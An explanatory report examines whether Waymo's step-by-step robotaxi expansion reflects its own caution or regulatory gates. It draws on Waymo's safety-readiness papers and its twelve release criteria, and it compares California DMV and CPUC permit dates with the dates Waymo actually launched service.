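# Whether Waymo's gradual rollout was chosen by the company or imposed by regulators

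## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, taxis that drive themselves. It began in January 2009 as a self-driving car project at Google, was renamed Waymo in December 2016, and is now a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. For most of the first decade, its test cars carried a safety driver, a trained employee who could take over from the automated system. Its passengers now ride in cars with no human driver. Waymo calls this rider-only operation, while regulators and older papers call it driverless.

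The company made the change by gradualism, meaning expansion in small steps: it removed the human driver, then added areas, road types, weather, vehicles and paying riders one at a time. Whether Waymo chose to proceed this way or regulators made it do so is a question about causes, and the answer may differ from step to step. The main dates are these:

- January 2009: Google starts the project and soon has a handful of cars on public roads.
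- Fall 2015: a blind man rides alone through Austin, Texas, in a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals.
- Late 2017: Waymo starts testing minivans without a safety driver in and around Phoenix, Arizona.
- December 2018: Waymo opens a ride-hailing service in Phoenix, with safety drivers on some of the rides.
- October 2020: Waymo opens rider-only service in Phoenix to the general public.
- August 2021: selected members of the public begin taking rides in San Francisco. Waymo's own staff start riding there without a safety driver in March 2022.
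- December 2022: Waymo applies for the last permit it needs to run a rider-only taxi service in California.
- November 2025: Waymo starts taking selected riders on freeways.
- September 2026: Waymo begins opening rider-only service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

By November 2026, Waymo operated in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A recall that month covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Ridership has grown much faster than the number of cities. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and ten times as many in the first half of 2026. *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh) attributes the rise to expansion into new markets. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in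 September 2026, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A rollout can therefore be gradual, with new conditions added one by one, even while ride numbers climb steeply.

### Why the steps need separate treatment

An automated driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as area, road type, speed and weather. Many of Waymo's steps enlarge the ODD. Driving on a freeway or in snow, for example, is a new task for a system developed on the streets of a warm, dry city. Charging a fare does not change the driving task. If a company already carries passengers for free on certain streets but does not charge them, the reason is more likely to be a legal obstacle or a business decision than unready technology.

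The legal obstacles also vary. Here, a gate means an outside approval that a company legally needs before taking a given step. Two California agencies have such gates. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves testing and deploying automated vehicles, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approves carrying passengers and charging fares. To change something later, such as its service area, a company files an advice letter asking CPUC staff to approve the change. Arizona, where Waymo first opened to the public, required much less.

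A regulatory requirement is binding if the company would have taken a step sooner without it. A speed limit of 70, for example, doesn't bind a driver who never goes above 50. Showing that Waymo needed a permit is therefore not enough to show that the permit slowed it down.

Weather and vehicles can also affect the pace of the rollout. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were driving into flooded streets. In that case, the company pulled back after its technology failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* noted that Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, handles snowy roads better and costs less to produce than the converted Jaguars already in the fleet. Waymo might wait for that car before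 entering a snowy city, partly for engineering reasons and partly because of cost.

### Three explanations

Waymo says it chose caution. As it opened rider-only service to the public in 2020, it published the safety framework that "guides our progress" (*Sharing our safety framework*, 2020). One of the two papers it released that day, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), covers how Waymo decides internally that it may use a given version of its system in a given place and manner, which it calls a readiness determination. The standard for a launch is the absence of unreasonable risk, which Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) describes as the current definition of safety in both industry and regulation. Waymo has given regulators the same explanation, writing in an advice letter to the CPUC that its safety readiness evaluations had guided every mile it drove.

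A company has an obvious reason to describe itself as careful, especially to an agency that is deciding on its application. One statement is more useful than the rest because Waymo made it just after receiving a permit. In the summer of 2026, the CPUC cleared Waymo to operate across 18 California counties, and Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp told the Los Angeles Times that "expansion will be gradual and guided by its safety framework". Karp was in effect predicting that Waymo would launch service some time after it was allowed to, which anyone can check by comparing the permit and launch dates.

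The second explanation is that external requirements and pressure made Waymo's rollout gradual. Some safety critics could accept this explanation and approve of the permits for restraining a company that would otherwise have moved too fast, while some opponents of regulation could accept it and object that the permits kept useful cars off the road. Both positions assume that Waymo would have moved faster if left alone.

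Regulators can put pressure on a company in ways other than requiring approval before a launch. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. It can also open a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. A state can withdraw permission, as California's DMV did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A measure taken after one launch can delay the next, but it can have delayed the earlier launch only if the company expected it.

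One piece of evidence fits this second explanation awkwardly because it links slow progress to too little regulation. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides there within months, but that progress is much slower in other places, "especially when a city or state lacks rules on robotaxis". A lack of rules prevents robotaxis from operating if existing law assumes a human driver and offers no way to apply for an exception, but it leaves them free to operate if the law allows whatever it does not forbid. Counting the rules in a state therefore will not show whether the law is blocking robotaxis there.

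The third explanation is that Waymo's technology, its finances and the fear of a crash left it little choice, with or without regulators. Clubic's French report *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* points out that Waymo long routed its cars around freeways although customers complained about the longer trips. Those complaints gave the company a commercial reason to start freeway driving earlier, so something must have outweighed them. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, has called freeway driving very easy to learn but very hard to master. New areas also need equipment outside the car. Scott Moura, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, told Mass Transit that a vehicle without internet connectivity could stall with "no way to get it unstuck".

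The financial evidence is mixed. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. The division also includes other ventures, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. Hubbard adds that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California are without a passenger, which makes each paid ride more expensive to provide. A company with these finances might well hesitate to open everywhere at once. But investors put $16 billion into Waymo in February 2026, so a shortage of cash is unlikely to have slowed the rollout since then.

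Fear of a crash is harder to classify than the other two because it can have several motives that look alike from outside. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had to suspend operations after an accident in 2023, and any rival could see that the same might happen to it. If Waymo feared lawsuits and the loss of its customers, it would have been careful even if it had needed no permits. If it feared that an agency would revoke its permit, then regulation influenced it, even though no approval was pending. If it held back because a death would be terrible, it chose caution in the ordinary sense.

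### Comparing permission with launch

One partial test is to compare, for each step of the rollout, the date Waymo got permission with the date it launched. A long gap suggests that the need for permission was not what delayed the launch, while an immediate launch suggests that it may have been.

The reasoning is easier to see with three dates. Let *P* be the day the last necessary permission arrives, *R* the day on which the company would have launched if no gate had existed, and *L* the day it does launch. The company has to wait for both, so *L* is the later of the two:

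*L* = max(*P*, *R*)

The gate is binding when *R* comes before *P*, and the delay it causes is *P* − *R*. Outsiders can usually find out *P* and *L*, but seldom *R*, which depends on decisions inside the company. If *L* falls well after *P*, however, *R* must equal *L*, and the gate caused no delay. If *L* and *P* coincide, outsiders can infer only that *R* was no later than *P*, so they can't tell how long the delay was, if any.

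In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi company applies on March 1, 2030 to carry paying riders in two towns, Alder and Birch, and the regulator approves both on September 1. Rides begin in Alder on September 2 and in Birch on June 1, 2031. The regulator cannot be the reason for the nine-month wait in Birch, because the company already had permission. In Alder, waiting for approval delayed the launch by five months if the company's engineers had cleared the town on April 1, but by only a day if they finished on August 31. The public dates are the same either way, so only an internal record could show which happened.

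Waymo's approval of summer 2026 is a similar case. It covered San Diego and Napa County, north of San Francisco, among other places. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo was opening San Diego to riders by September 2, but Napa's approval came with no launch date. Mass Transit quoted Moura on the timing of the new Bay Area service: "It's not a time-based thing. It's a performance-based thing." So the permit may have been the binding constraint in San Diego, but it was not in Napa. Even San Diego is doubtful, because Waymo opened Denver and Tampa at the same time under other states' laws. The shared timing looks more like the company's scheduling than the effect of one agency's decision.

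The case also shows how much the answer depends on which dates one picks. The right starting point is the last approval that the step required. For San Diego that was the CPUC's, because Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in the new area without it. Counting instead from November 2025, when the DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area, gives a wait of some ten months and makes regulation look irrelevant. The right launch date is that of the first ride for which Waymo needed the permission, since the company has often admitted its own staff first, then selected riders, then everyone.

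Even with the right dates, a long gap can understate the effect of regulation, because rules shape a company's plans long before it applies for anything. Managers who expect a slow or hostile agency may send their engineers to another state, or put off work on a feature they don't expect to be allowed to use. When they do apply, *R* is late and the gap is long, so the gate seems not to have caused the delay even though it did. Internal safety work may also be partly a response to regulation. Moura noted that the DMV's regulations require each company to have a safety case, a structured account of why its system is safe, so part of what Waymo presents as its own discipline would be a legal duty in California anyway.

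A short gap between approval and launch can mislead in the opposite direction. Companies choose when to file, and one that applies only when it is nearly ready will launch soon after every approval, just as a company held back by regulators would. The filing date helps a little. If the agency answers within weeks, its review can have delayed the launch by only those weeks after filing. Waymo filed its request for the 18 counties in January 2026 and waited until summer, so the review may have delayed its launch in San Diego, but the dates don't prove that it did.

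The permit requirement and the company's own caution can also each be enough to delay a launch. If the permit arrived in June and the engineers finished in June, abolishing the requirement would not have brought the launch forward, and neither would bolder engineers. By the definition above, the requirement was not binding. It would still be odd to conclude that it did not matter, because it would have stopped a more reckless company. Comparing the dates can help show whether Waymo needed restraining, but it can't show whether the rules could have restrained it.

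A gap also cannot show whether the company was cautious or its cars were not ready. *R* is the day the company would have launched, and it would be equally late whether the cars could not yet do the job or they could but managers wanted more proof. Moura's "performance-based" fits both cases. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as what rivals with comparable or weaker systems were willing to do under the same rules, or a record of Waymo holding back a system that already worked.

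## How Waymo decides it is ready

One good candidate for such a record dates from long before the project had paying passengers. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) gives the company's own account. In the fall of 2012, Google's engineers had software that could drive a Lexus along a freeway lane, and they lent the cars to Google employees outside the team for the freeway part of their commutes. The volunteers drove to the freeway, merged, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They had signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time, and they knew they were on camera. They found their commutes less tiring, and one woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. But they also stopped watching the road. One volunteer turned around at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

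The problem was the handoff, the moment when the car needs a person to take over. Google cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 480 to 760 feet in that time. The engineers worked on features to keep drivers alert, then gave up on that and set out to build cars that needed no human driver.

That decision had a commercial cost. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the company had seen highway driving as a quick way to get on the market (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*). Other carmakers went on to offer features similar to the one Google dropped. Neither Krafcik, in that report, nor Google, in its own account, attributed the decision to a regulator.

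The accounts differ. Google dated the test to 2012, while a Waymo spokeswoman told Dave that the filmed tests were in 2013. Krafcik said that the company changed course a couple of days after a tester fell asleep, but Crider (2020) quotes him as saying that it shut the project down "after just a few weeks". These accounts could all describe one long test, but Krafcik joined only in 2015 and did not witness it. Google told the story publicly in its monthly report for October 2015, which Fortune (2015) covered, about three years after the test began. By then it had an interest in explaining why full automation was the better goal. Google also gave a second motive, serving people who cannot drive.

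Still, Google gave up a faster route to market because of what it saw in its own tests, which is evidence of voluntary caution. But the decision was about what to build, so it does not show how quickly Waymo would launch a driverless car once it had one.

### Purposeful gradualism

The main evidence for the later launches is a set of papers by Waymo's staff. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes how the company enters a new place or new conditions. Employees first drive the cars manually. The automated system then drives with a trained operator on board, and the operator leaves only when Waymo has determined that the car is ready to drive without one. The company committed to taking this last step with "purposeful gradualism", starting with a small area and few trips and adding more as the system performs as expected. In early 2020, only 5 to 10 percent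 of its weekly rides in Arizona were driverless.

Waymo determines whether its system is ready before it uses a new software version, changes major hardware, removes the human operator or significantly enlarges the operational design domain (ODD). A car that is ready for 25-mph residential streets may need a separate analysis before it enters faster, mixed traffic. Staff set performance criteria for the new conditions, estimate how the system will perform on each one, and judge the results together. If they can't establish that the system is ready, Waymo delays the step while it works on the problems.

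The 2020 paper also gives an engineering reason for starting small. Waymo operates its own cars, so it can watch a small fleet closely, detect a fault and correct it across every vehicle. A manufacturer that sells cars to the public has much less control after the sale. A small launch is therefore partly a way for Waymo to gather evidence it can't get beforehand.

Waymo knew of arguments for going faster. It cited *The Enemy of Good* (2017), in which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued that waiting for nearly perfect automated vehicles could lead to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths over many years. Waymo itself called the deaths that such vehicles could prevent a major reason to deploy them quickly. If that is right, each month of delay reduces safety as well as revenue, and a company that cares only about safety would not always choose the slower rollout.

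It is harder to establish when this process began to govern launches. Waymo published its description of the process in October 2020, almost three years after it began testing without safety drivers. An earlier report, Waymo (2017), covered its safety program after 3.5 million miles of self-driving on public roads. In *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023), Waymo says it has relied on the framework for many years and credits it with enabling the launch of its driverless service. This is plausible, but it is Waymo's own account.

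### Turning the process into a safety case

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo tries to justify this process in a formal safety case. It divides hazards into three kinds: architectural, such as a blind spot between sensors; behavioral, such as driving too close to a cyclist; and operational, such as a stranger getting into the car. For each testing method, Waymo has to argue that the pass mark is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. A missed target delays approval of the release.

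Waymo presents this standard as at least partly mandatory. Favarò and colleagues describe the absence of unreasonable risk as a regulatory requirement for putting vehicles on US roads. They add that some of Waymo's methods use a wider definition of risk, which includes how risky people perceive the cars to be and legal risk, meaning traffic law and the broader rules a company must meet to operate on public roads. Waymo's internal process therefore already takes some account of regulators.

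### The twelve criteria

The 2023 paper described how to argue that a pass mark is reasonable but did not list the pass marks. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) partly filled that gap by listing the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a release, which fall into three broad groups.

| Group | Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Design and engineering | System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
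| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each written requirement |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | Emergency responses to other road users, compared with a model human driver |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human rates |
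| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that need retrieving |
| | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in tests and on the road |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High-severity assessment | Situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often staff discover new ones |
| Managing problems | Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, rated by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
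| | Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low" after staff have tried to reduce them |
| | Field safety | New problems in service, which may lead Waymo to suspend part or all of it |

These criteria cover both how the car drives and whether staff have done their work. Under risk management, for example, any risk that stays above "very low" becomes an escalated issue with a deadline. Waymo considers this criterion met if reviewers have approved each issue and staff are meeting the deadlines. As worded, this seems to allow a release with known problems still open, as long as someone senior has accepted them.

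Waymo also sets its targets for stopped and stranded cars partly according to how large the deployment will be, so the same software can be ready for a small service but not for a large one. If each car blocked a lane once a month, ten cars would be a nuisance, but a thousand would block lanes more than 30 times a day.

### Collision avoidance testing

Collision avoidance testing covers only how the car responds to dangerous situations that somebody else causes. For instance, another driver might run a red light at high speed or suddenly change lanes, and the automated system has to brake or swerve.

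Waymo compares its system with a simulated driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which uses research on how quickly people react and how they brake or steer. The simulated driver is sober and never looks away from the danger. No real person drives like that all the time, since everyone sometimes glances at the controls or reaches for something. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent when it replaced the responding driver.

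NIEON also has an advantage over a real human, who has to pick one maneuver in an instant. For each scenario, the software simulates the model driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, then counts the best result. Partly for this reason, Waymo doesn't require its system to beat NIEON in every scenario.

Instead, it groups scenarios by type of conflict and by who else is involved, and requires comparable or better results across the groups. Suppose a test has 90 scenarios with other cars and 10 with cyclists. The system does better than NIEON in 60 of the car scenarios and worse in 10, but with cyclists it does better in one and worse in eight. The overall result of 61 better and 18 worse looks strong, but looking at the cyclist group separately would reveal a serious weakness.

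The scenarios come from human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's own driving and experts' knowledge of the area. Engineers stage many of them on a test track, record the sensor data and run new software on the recordings, so they can finish an evaluation within several weeks. Kusano and colleagues say that a service may start in a small area and expand within months as evidence accumulates. So this test alone does not explain waits of several years, although failing it might.

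By design, the test leaves out sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately. It also does not weight scenarios by how often they occur, so a good score does not translate into a crash rate.

### Predicted collision risk

Waymo had to rely on predicted crash rates when it opened its rider-only service to the public in October 2020. It had driven 74,000 miles without a human driver, far fewer than the hundreds of millions, or even billions, that RAND has estimated it would take to demonstrate safety by counting crashes.

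One way to predict crashes is to study moments when a safety driver took control. Suppose she brakes because a pedestrian steps into the road. Engineers simulate what would have happened if the automated system had kept driving, which includes modelling the pedestrian's response. If the simulation ends in a collision, they estimate its severity and add it to the count of predicted crashes. The 2020 paper calls this counterfactual simulation. Waymo considers the method highly credible because the software under test actually drove most of the miles. The company can also run new software on recordings of old trips, which is much faster.

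Waymo then compares the predicted rates with those of human drivers at each level of severity. This requires a human rate for similar roads and conditions, but the records are patchy, especially for the worst crashes. Waymo acknowledged considerable uncertainty both in how people would react and in the human benchmark. By 2025, the review also covered how much confidence to place in the comparison, whether the new software does worse than earlier versions, and how the car behaves in particular kinds of encounter. The estimate now uses collisions and near-collisions from past operations as well as simulated ones, so each launch can improve the evidence for the next.

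### Who approves a release

Each method has an owner, a specialist who maintains it and writes a report on the release under review. The owners present their reports to the Safety Framework Steering Committee, a group of senior technical and business managers, which drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision. In 2020, Waymo said the Board was made up of executives from its safety, engineering and product teams.

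The same people set the targets before each evaluation. Owners propose them, the committee turns them into guidance, and the Board approves or changes them. This makes it harder for managers to lower the targets after a disappointing result. However, the Board also makes the final decision, and the results don't add up to a single score, so two careful boards could reach different decisions from the same twelve reports. Favarò and colleagues say that a fully quantitative total is not currently achievable and that no criterion formally outranks the others.

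Waymo has some internal checks. The people who write the safety case are independent of those who run the tests, and another reviewer looks for bias. Once the cars are on the road, on-call engineers can restrict all or part of the fleet at any hour.

### How approval sets the pace

The Safety Board also decides how Waymo may use a release, and these decisions are how the process most directly makes the rollout gradual. The Board can exclude a condition such as dense fog from the ODD until the evidence improves. It can introduce a release across the fleet in phases, so that a fault first shows up in a few cars. It can also limit the total miles the fleet may drive and divide those miles unevenly between cities.

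The effect of a mileage limit is easy to calculate. If a system has *λ* serious crashes per mile and the Board allows *M* miles, the expected number of serious crashes is

*E* = *λM*

If crashes occur independently, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − *e*^(−*λM*). Waymo doesn't publish its limits or targets, so the following figures assume, for illustration, one serious crash in every 10 million miles.

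| Miles allowed | Expected serious crashes | Chance of at least one | Expected crashes if the true rate is three times as high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% | 0.3 |
| 5 million | 0.5 | 39% | 1.5 |
| 20 million | 2 | 86% | 6 |

Even when Waymo's prediction looks good, a low limit reduces the harm to the public if it turns out to be wrong. The last column shows that if the prediction is too optimistic by a factor of three, the result is an average of 0.2 extra serious crashes over 1 million miles, but four over 20 million.

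It also slows learning about the worst crashes. After *M* miles without a serious crash, the highest plausible rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/*M*. A million clean miles would rule out only rates above three per million miles, which is 30 times the assumed rate. Waymo would need about 30 million miles without a serious crash to confirm the assumed rate. It therefore has to rely largely on minor collisions, near-misses and simulation when deciding whether to raise a low limit.

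Dividing the miles differently between cities can reduce risk without reducing total mileage. Suppose the Board allows 2 million miles across a dry city, where the assumed rate applies, and a rainy one, where the rate might be four times as high. An equal split gives 0.5 expected serious crashes. Giving the dry city 1.5 million miles and the rainy city 500,000 lowers this to 0.35. To people in the rainy city, the service would seem slow to arrive, and they might blame a local regulator that had no part in the decision.

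A mileage limit, like a permit, holds Waymo back only if the company would otherwise have expanded more. These controls show that Waymo can restrain itself, but establishing whether it has done so would require comparing the limits with how much driving its operations teams could have supported at the time.

### How much the papers prove

The nearest thing to such evidence is a footnote in which Favarò and colleagues write that single events have in the past blocked an entire deployment and restricted an active one. If so, the review has real consequences. But they name no event, date or city, so an outsider can't check whether the company acted on its own findings, in response to a public crash, or because an agency had started asking questions.

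The missing targets are a bigger problem for determining who imposed the caution, because a company can be cautious by setting a higher safety standard for the same car. Suppose a system is as safe as an average driver in January and twice as safe in December. A company that requires parity can launch in January, while one that requires double the safety has to wait until December. Both could honestly say they launched when their systems were ready. Without a published target, outsiders can't tell whether a company launched later because its managers set a stricter standard or because its engineering was slower.

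Waymo has given reasons for withholding the numbers. In 2020 it described its specific collision avoidance scenarios and metrics as proprietary. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first settle which measures to use and then agree on minimum benchmarks, and they refer readers to other publications for some of Waymo's methods for setting targets. These reasons are understandable for a company with competitors, but without the numbers the public can't tell whether a given launch met a demanding standard.

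The papers also have a policy purpose. In 2021, Waymo proposed to the US Department of Transportation that regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases. A convincing account of Waymo's internal review supports that proposal. The papers, written by Waymo employees, may describe the review accurately, but they also describe the kind of oversight the company wanted.

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, has warned more generally that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to argue that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Favarò and colleagues accept that this could apply to Waymo. In response, they added columns for limitations and counterarguments to the tables in which staff set out each claim, and had different people write and review the case. They also published the method so that outsiders could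 criticize it. Those steps should help, but Favarò and colleagues present the method without its results, and they acknowledge that a well-made argument does not imply that the driving system is good.

Outside auditors have seen more. Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had reviewed its program for working with police, firefighters and other emergency responders. Waymo (2025) reported that the same firm had audited its safety case program and its remote assistance, in which staff give a car extra information about unusual situations. The auditors read policies and interviewed employees over several months, and watched the remote assistance operation for several days. They concluded that the safety case program followed an international standard and the guidance of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body.

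The auditors checked whether staff applied the policies, which makes it less likely that the process exists mainly on paper. But these findings come from Waymo's announcement, and they cover how the company manages its safety case, not whether the Safety Board's targets were strict enough or whether any particular city was ready. A company could follow its procedures and still approve a car with a dangerous flaw, as the freeway and school-bus failures of 2025 and 2026 suggest. The audit also came five years after Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix, so it can't confirm how executives made that decision.

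## California's permits and when Waymo used them

Waymo's accounts of its internal reviews give almost no dates for particular launches, but California's agencies publish the dates of their approvals. This makes the state a good place to compare when Waymo received permission with when it launched. A company needs approval from both the DMV and the CPUC before it can sell driverless rides there, and it usually has to apply to both again before it enters new territory.

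### What the two agencies examine

The DMV decides whether automated vehicles may use public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means putting the vehicles into public service. When Waymo first sought to test without drivers in California, the rules required a company to train its test drivers and carry $5 million of insurance. For driverless tests, the company also had to keep a communication link with the car and give police a plan for dealing with the vehicle.

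A manufacturer applying to the DMV for deployment must specify its vehicles' operational design domain (ODD). According to CPUC staff in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the DMV checks that the manufacturer has supplied all the required information and certifications, and must be satisfied that the vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. To cover a larger area, a manufacturer must amend its application and wait for the DMV's answer.

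The CPUC regulates the taxi service. Its pilot permits let a company carry passengers for free, and its deployment permits let the company charge them. Each type has one version for cars with a safety driver and another for cars without one, so a company that goes through every stage needs four approvals. Waymo received all four between July 2019 and August 2023.

To charge for driverless rides, a company must hold a DMV deployment permit, insure its cars and submit a passenger safety plan. The plan must explain how riders will find the right car and reach staff during a trip, what happens if a hostile person approaches, and how passengers with disabilities can use these services. The plan does not have to cover driving performance, such as how well the car brakes for a cyclist.

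The commissioners vote on a company's first application to charge for driverless rides. Staff can approve later changes, but they decide only whether the revised plan meets the requirements the commissioners have already set. When San Diego's transit agency objected in 2026 that stalled Waymos could block its trolley tracks, staff answered that safe driving was a matter for the DMV.

Of the DMV and the CPUC, only the DMV judges the driving. CPUC staff say the DMV works from the manufacturer's application, and they mention no road tests by the state. The legal test is also very close to Waymo's internal standard, the absence of unreasonable risk. If Waymo applies that standard honestly, it will seldom ask for permission that a competent DMV reviewer would refuse. A clean record of approvals could therefore mean that the DMV is lenient or that Waymo is careful before it applies.

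Waymo decides how quickly to expand within the area its permits cover. Its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) lists the conditions the DMV approved: all times of day, all speed limits, all road types including freeways, and all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo told the CPUC that it might at times operate in only some of these conditions, and that it would validate its technology in each new area before driving there without a human.

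### From free rides to fares

The DMV gave Waymo a permit to test without a driver in October 2018. The permit at first covered only Mountain View, where Waymo has its headquarters, and a few neighboring cities. Waymo's staff started taking driverless rides in San Francisco in March 2022, about 41 months after the permit was issued. Waymo could therefore lawfully run driverless cars on some California streets for years before it did so in San Francisco, but the gap doesn't establish that it could have started there in 2018 and chose to wait.

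Permission to charge came in stages. The DMV issued Waymo's deployment permit on September 30, 2021, initially for cars with safety drivers. On February 28, 2022, Waymo gained the right to collect fares in those cars, where rides had previously had to be free (CPUC, 2022). The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* lists a driverless pilot permit issued on November 18, 2022, which allowed Waymo to give the public free rides in cars without a driver. Waymo applied to charge for those rides 24 days later, on December 12.

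That application took 241 days. The commission had a draft approval by the end of May 2023, but San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2023), and two other city bodies objected to it. The commissioners planned to vote on June 29, postponed the vote to July 13, and postponed it again to August 10, when they approved the application by three votes to one. The two postponements account for six weeks of the 241 days.

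This is the clearest case in California of a permit requirement delaying Waymo. The company already had permission to carry passengers in driverless cars and lacked only the right to charge them. If Waymo would have started charging the day it applied, the wait cost it eight months of fares. The loss may be smaller, because Waymo sometimes chooses to keep rides free for a while. In Los Angeles in 2024, it had permission to charge from March 1 but waited until April.

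The delay reduced Waymo's revenue but didn't stop its cars from driving. It may still have slowed the rollout indirectly, because a company that can't charge for rides loses more money with every car it adds.

Waymo also applied to charge for driverless rides 13 months after Cruise, which applied in November 2021 and received its permit on June 2, 2022. The CPUC let Cruise run 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 miles an hour. A company willing to start with a limited service could therefore get a permit. Waymo might have been less ready than Cruise, or less willing to launch on those terms, but the slow 2023 vote cannot explain why it applied so much later.

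Waymo's permit had few conditions of that kind. In San Francisco's request for a rehearing, SFMTA and the same two city bodies complained that the CPUC had set no limits on Waymo's area, hours or fleet size. Waymo kept a waiting list in the city until June 2024, although the CPUC did not require one. Either caution or a shortage of cars could explain the list.

### The later reviews

After the 2023 vote, Waymo needed only staff approval to extend the paid service. The table compares that first application with the three that followed. The CPUC's letter gives the date the DMV approved each larger area but not the date Waymo applied to the DMV, so the figures leave out the DMV's review time.

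| Application | DMV approval | Filed with CPUC | CPUC approval | Days Waymo took to file | Days CPUC took |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Paid driverless rides in San Francisco | – | Dec. 12, 2022 | Aug. 10, 2023 | – | 241 |
| Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | Jan. 11, 2024 | Jan. 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 8 | 42 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 9 | 54 |
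| 18 counties and the Ojai | Nov. 21, 2025 | Jan. 28, 2026 | Aug. 14, 2026 | 68 | 198 |

Staff suspended Waymo's 2024 application on February 21, until June 19 at the latest (Blalock, 2024, *Waymo's Plans for Expansion Halted by California Regulators*), but approved it nine days later. A spokesperson said staff had needed time to review 81 responses and five protests (Blalock, 2024, *Waymo Can Now Expand to Los Angeles and San Francisco Peninsula*). Two county and city bodies, a San Francisco transport agency and a group of taxi workers asked the commissioners to overturn the decision. Waymo could use the approval while the request was pending, and the commissioners upheld it on June 20.

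Staff took 12 days longer to review the 2025 application, which nobody protested, than the contested 2024 application, so opposition alone doesn't predict how long a review will last.

### The 18-county application

On November 21, 2025, the DMV approved Waymo to operate driverless vehicles, including the Ojai van, in large parts of Northern and Southern California. These areas included San Diego and Sacramento, but Waymo could not sell driverless rides there until the CPUC approved a revised passenger safety plan.

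Waymo took 68 days to submit that plan, compared with eight or nine for each of the previous two. The CPUC had nothing to review during that time, so Waymo was not waiting for the agency. In December, a power outage in San Francisco disrupted Waymo's service, and the plan Waymo filed in January described a team that prepares for such events. Waymo may have spent some of the extra time rewriting the plan after the outage.

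Staff received 29 letters of support, from groups including blind Californians, cyclists, chambers of commerce and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab committee each protested. The agency cited the outage as a warning that stalled cars might disrupt its buses and trolleys, and argued that local governments should have a say. The committee feared for taxi drivers' jobs.

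Waymo replied that neither protest challenged the safety plan. Staff agreed, and directed the arguments about local control to a separate rulemaking on automated vehicles, which was still under way in August 2026. The commission therefore cleared the expansion without first changing who decides where robotaxis may operate.

By late February, staff had suspended the application through June 27. The CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* notes that such suspensions are common and do not affect a company's existing service. On May 1, more than three months after the filing, staff asked further questions about how Waymo keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars and how it protects riders during major disruptions.

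Both questions had a practical basis. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026) that police had found two 15-year-olds with alcohol and toy guns in a Waymo car. In an account of the outage, Waymo told the CPUC that it knew of two cases in which first responders had disengaged its cars and moved them by hand.

Waymo answered in 14 days, describing age checks when people open an account, ways of detecting minors inside the car, and its incident response teams. A second comment period ended on May 28 with eight letters of support and no protests. Staff approved the plan 78 days later, seven weeks past the original suspension date.

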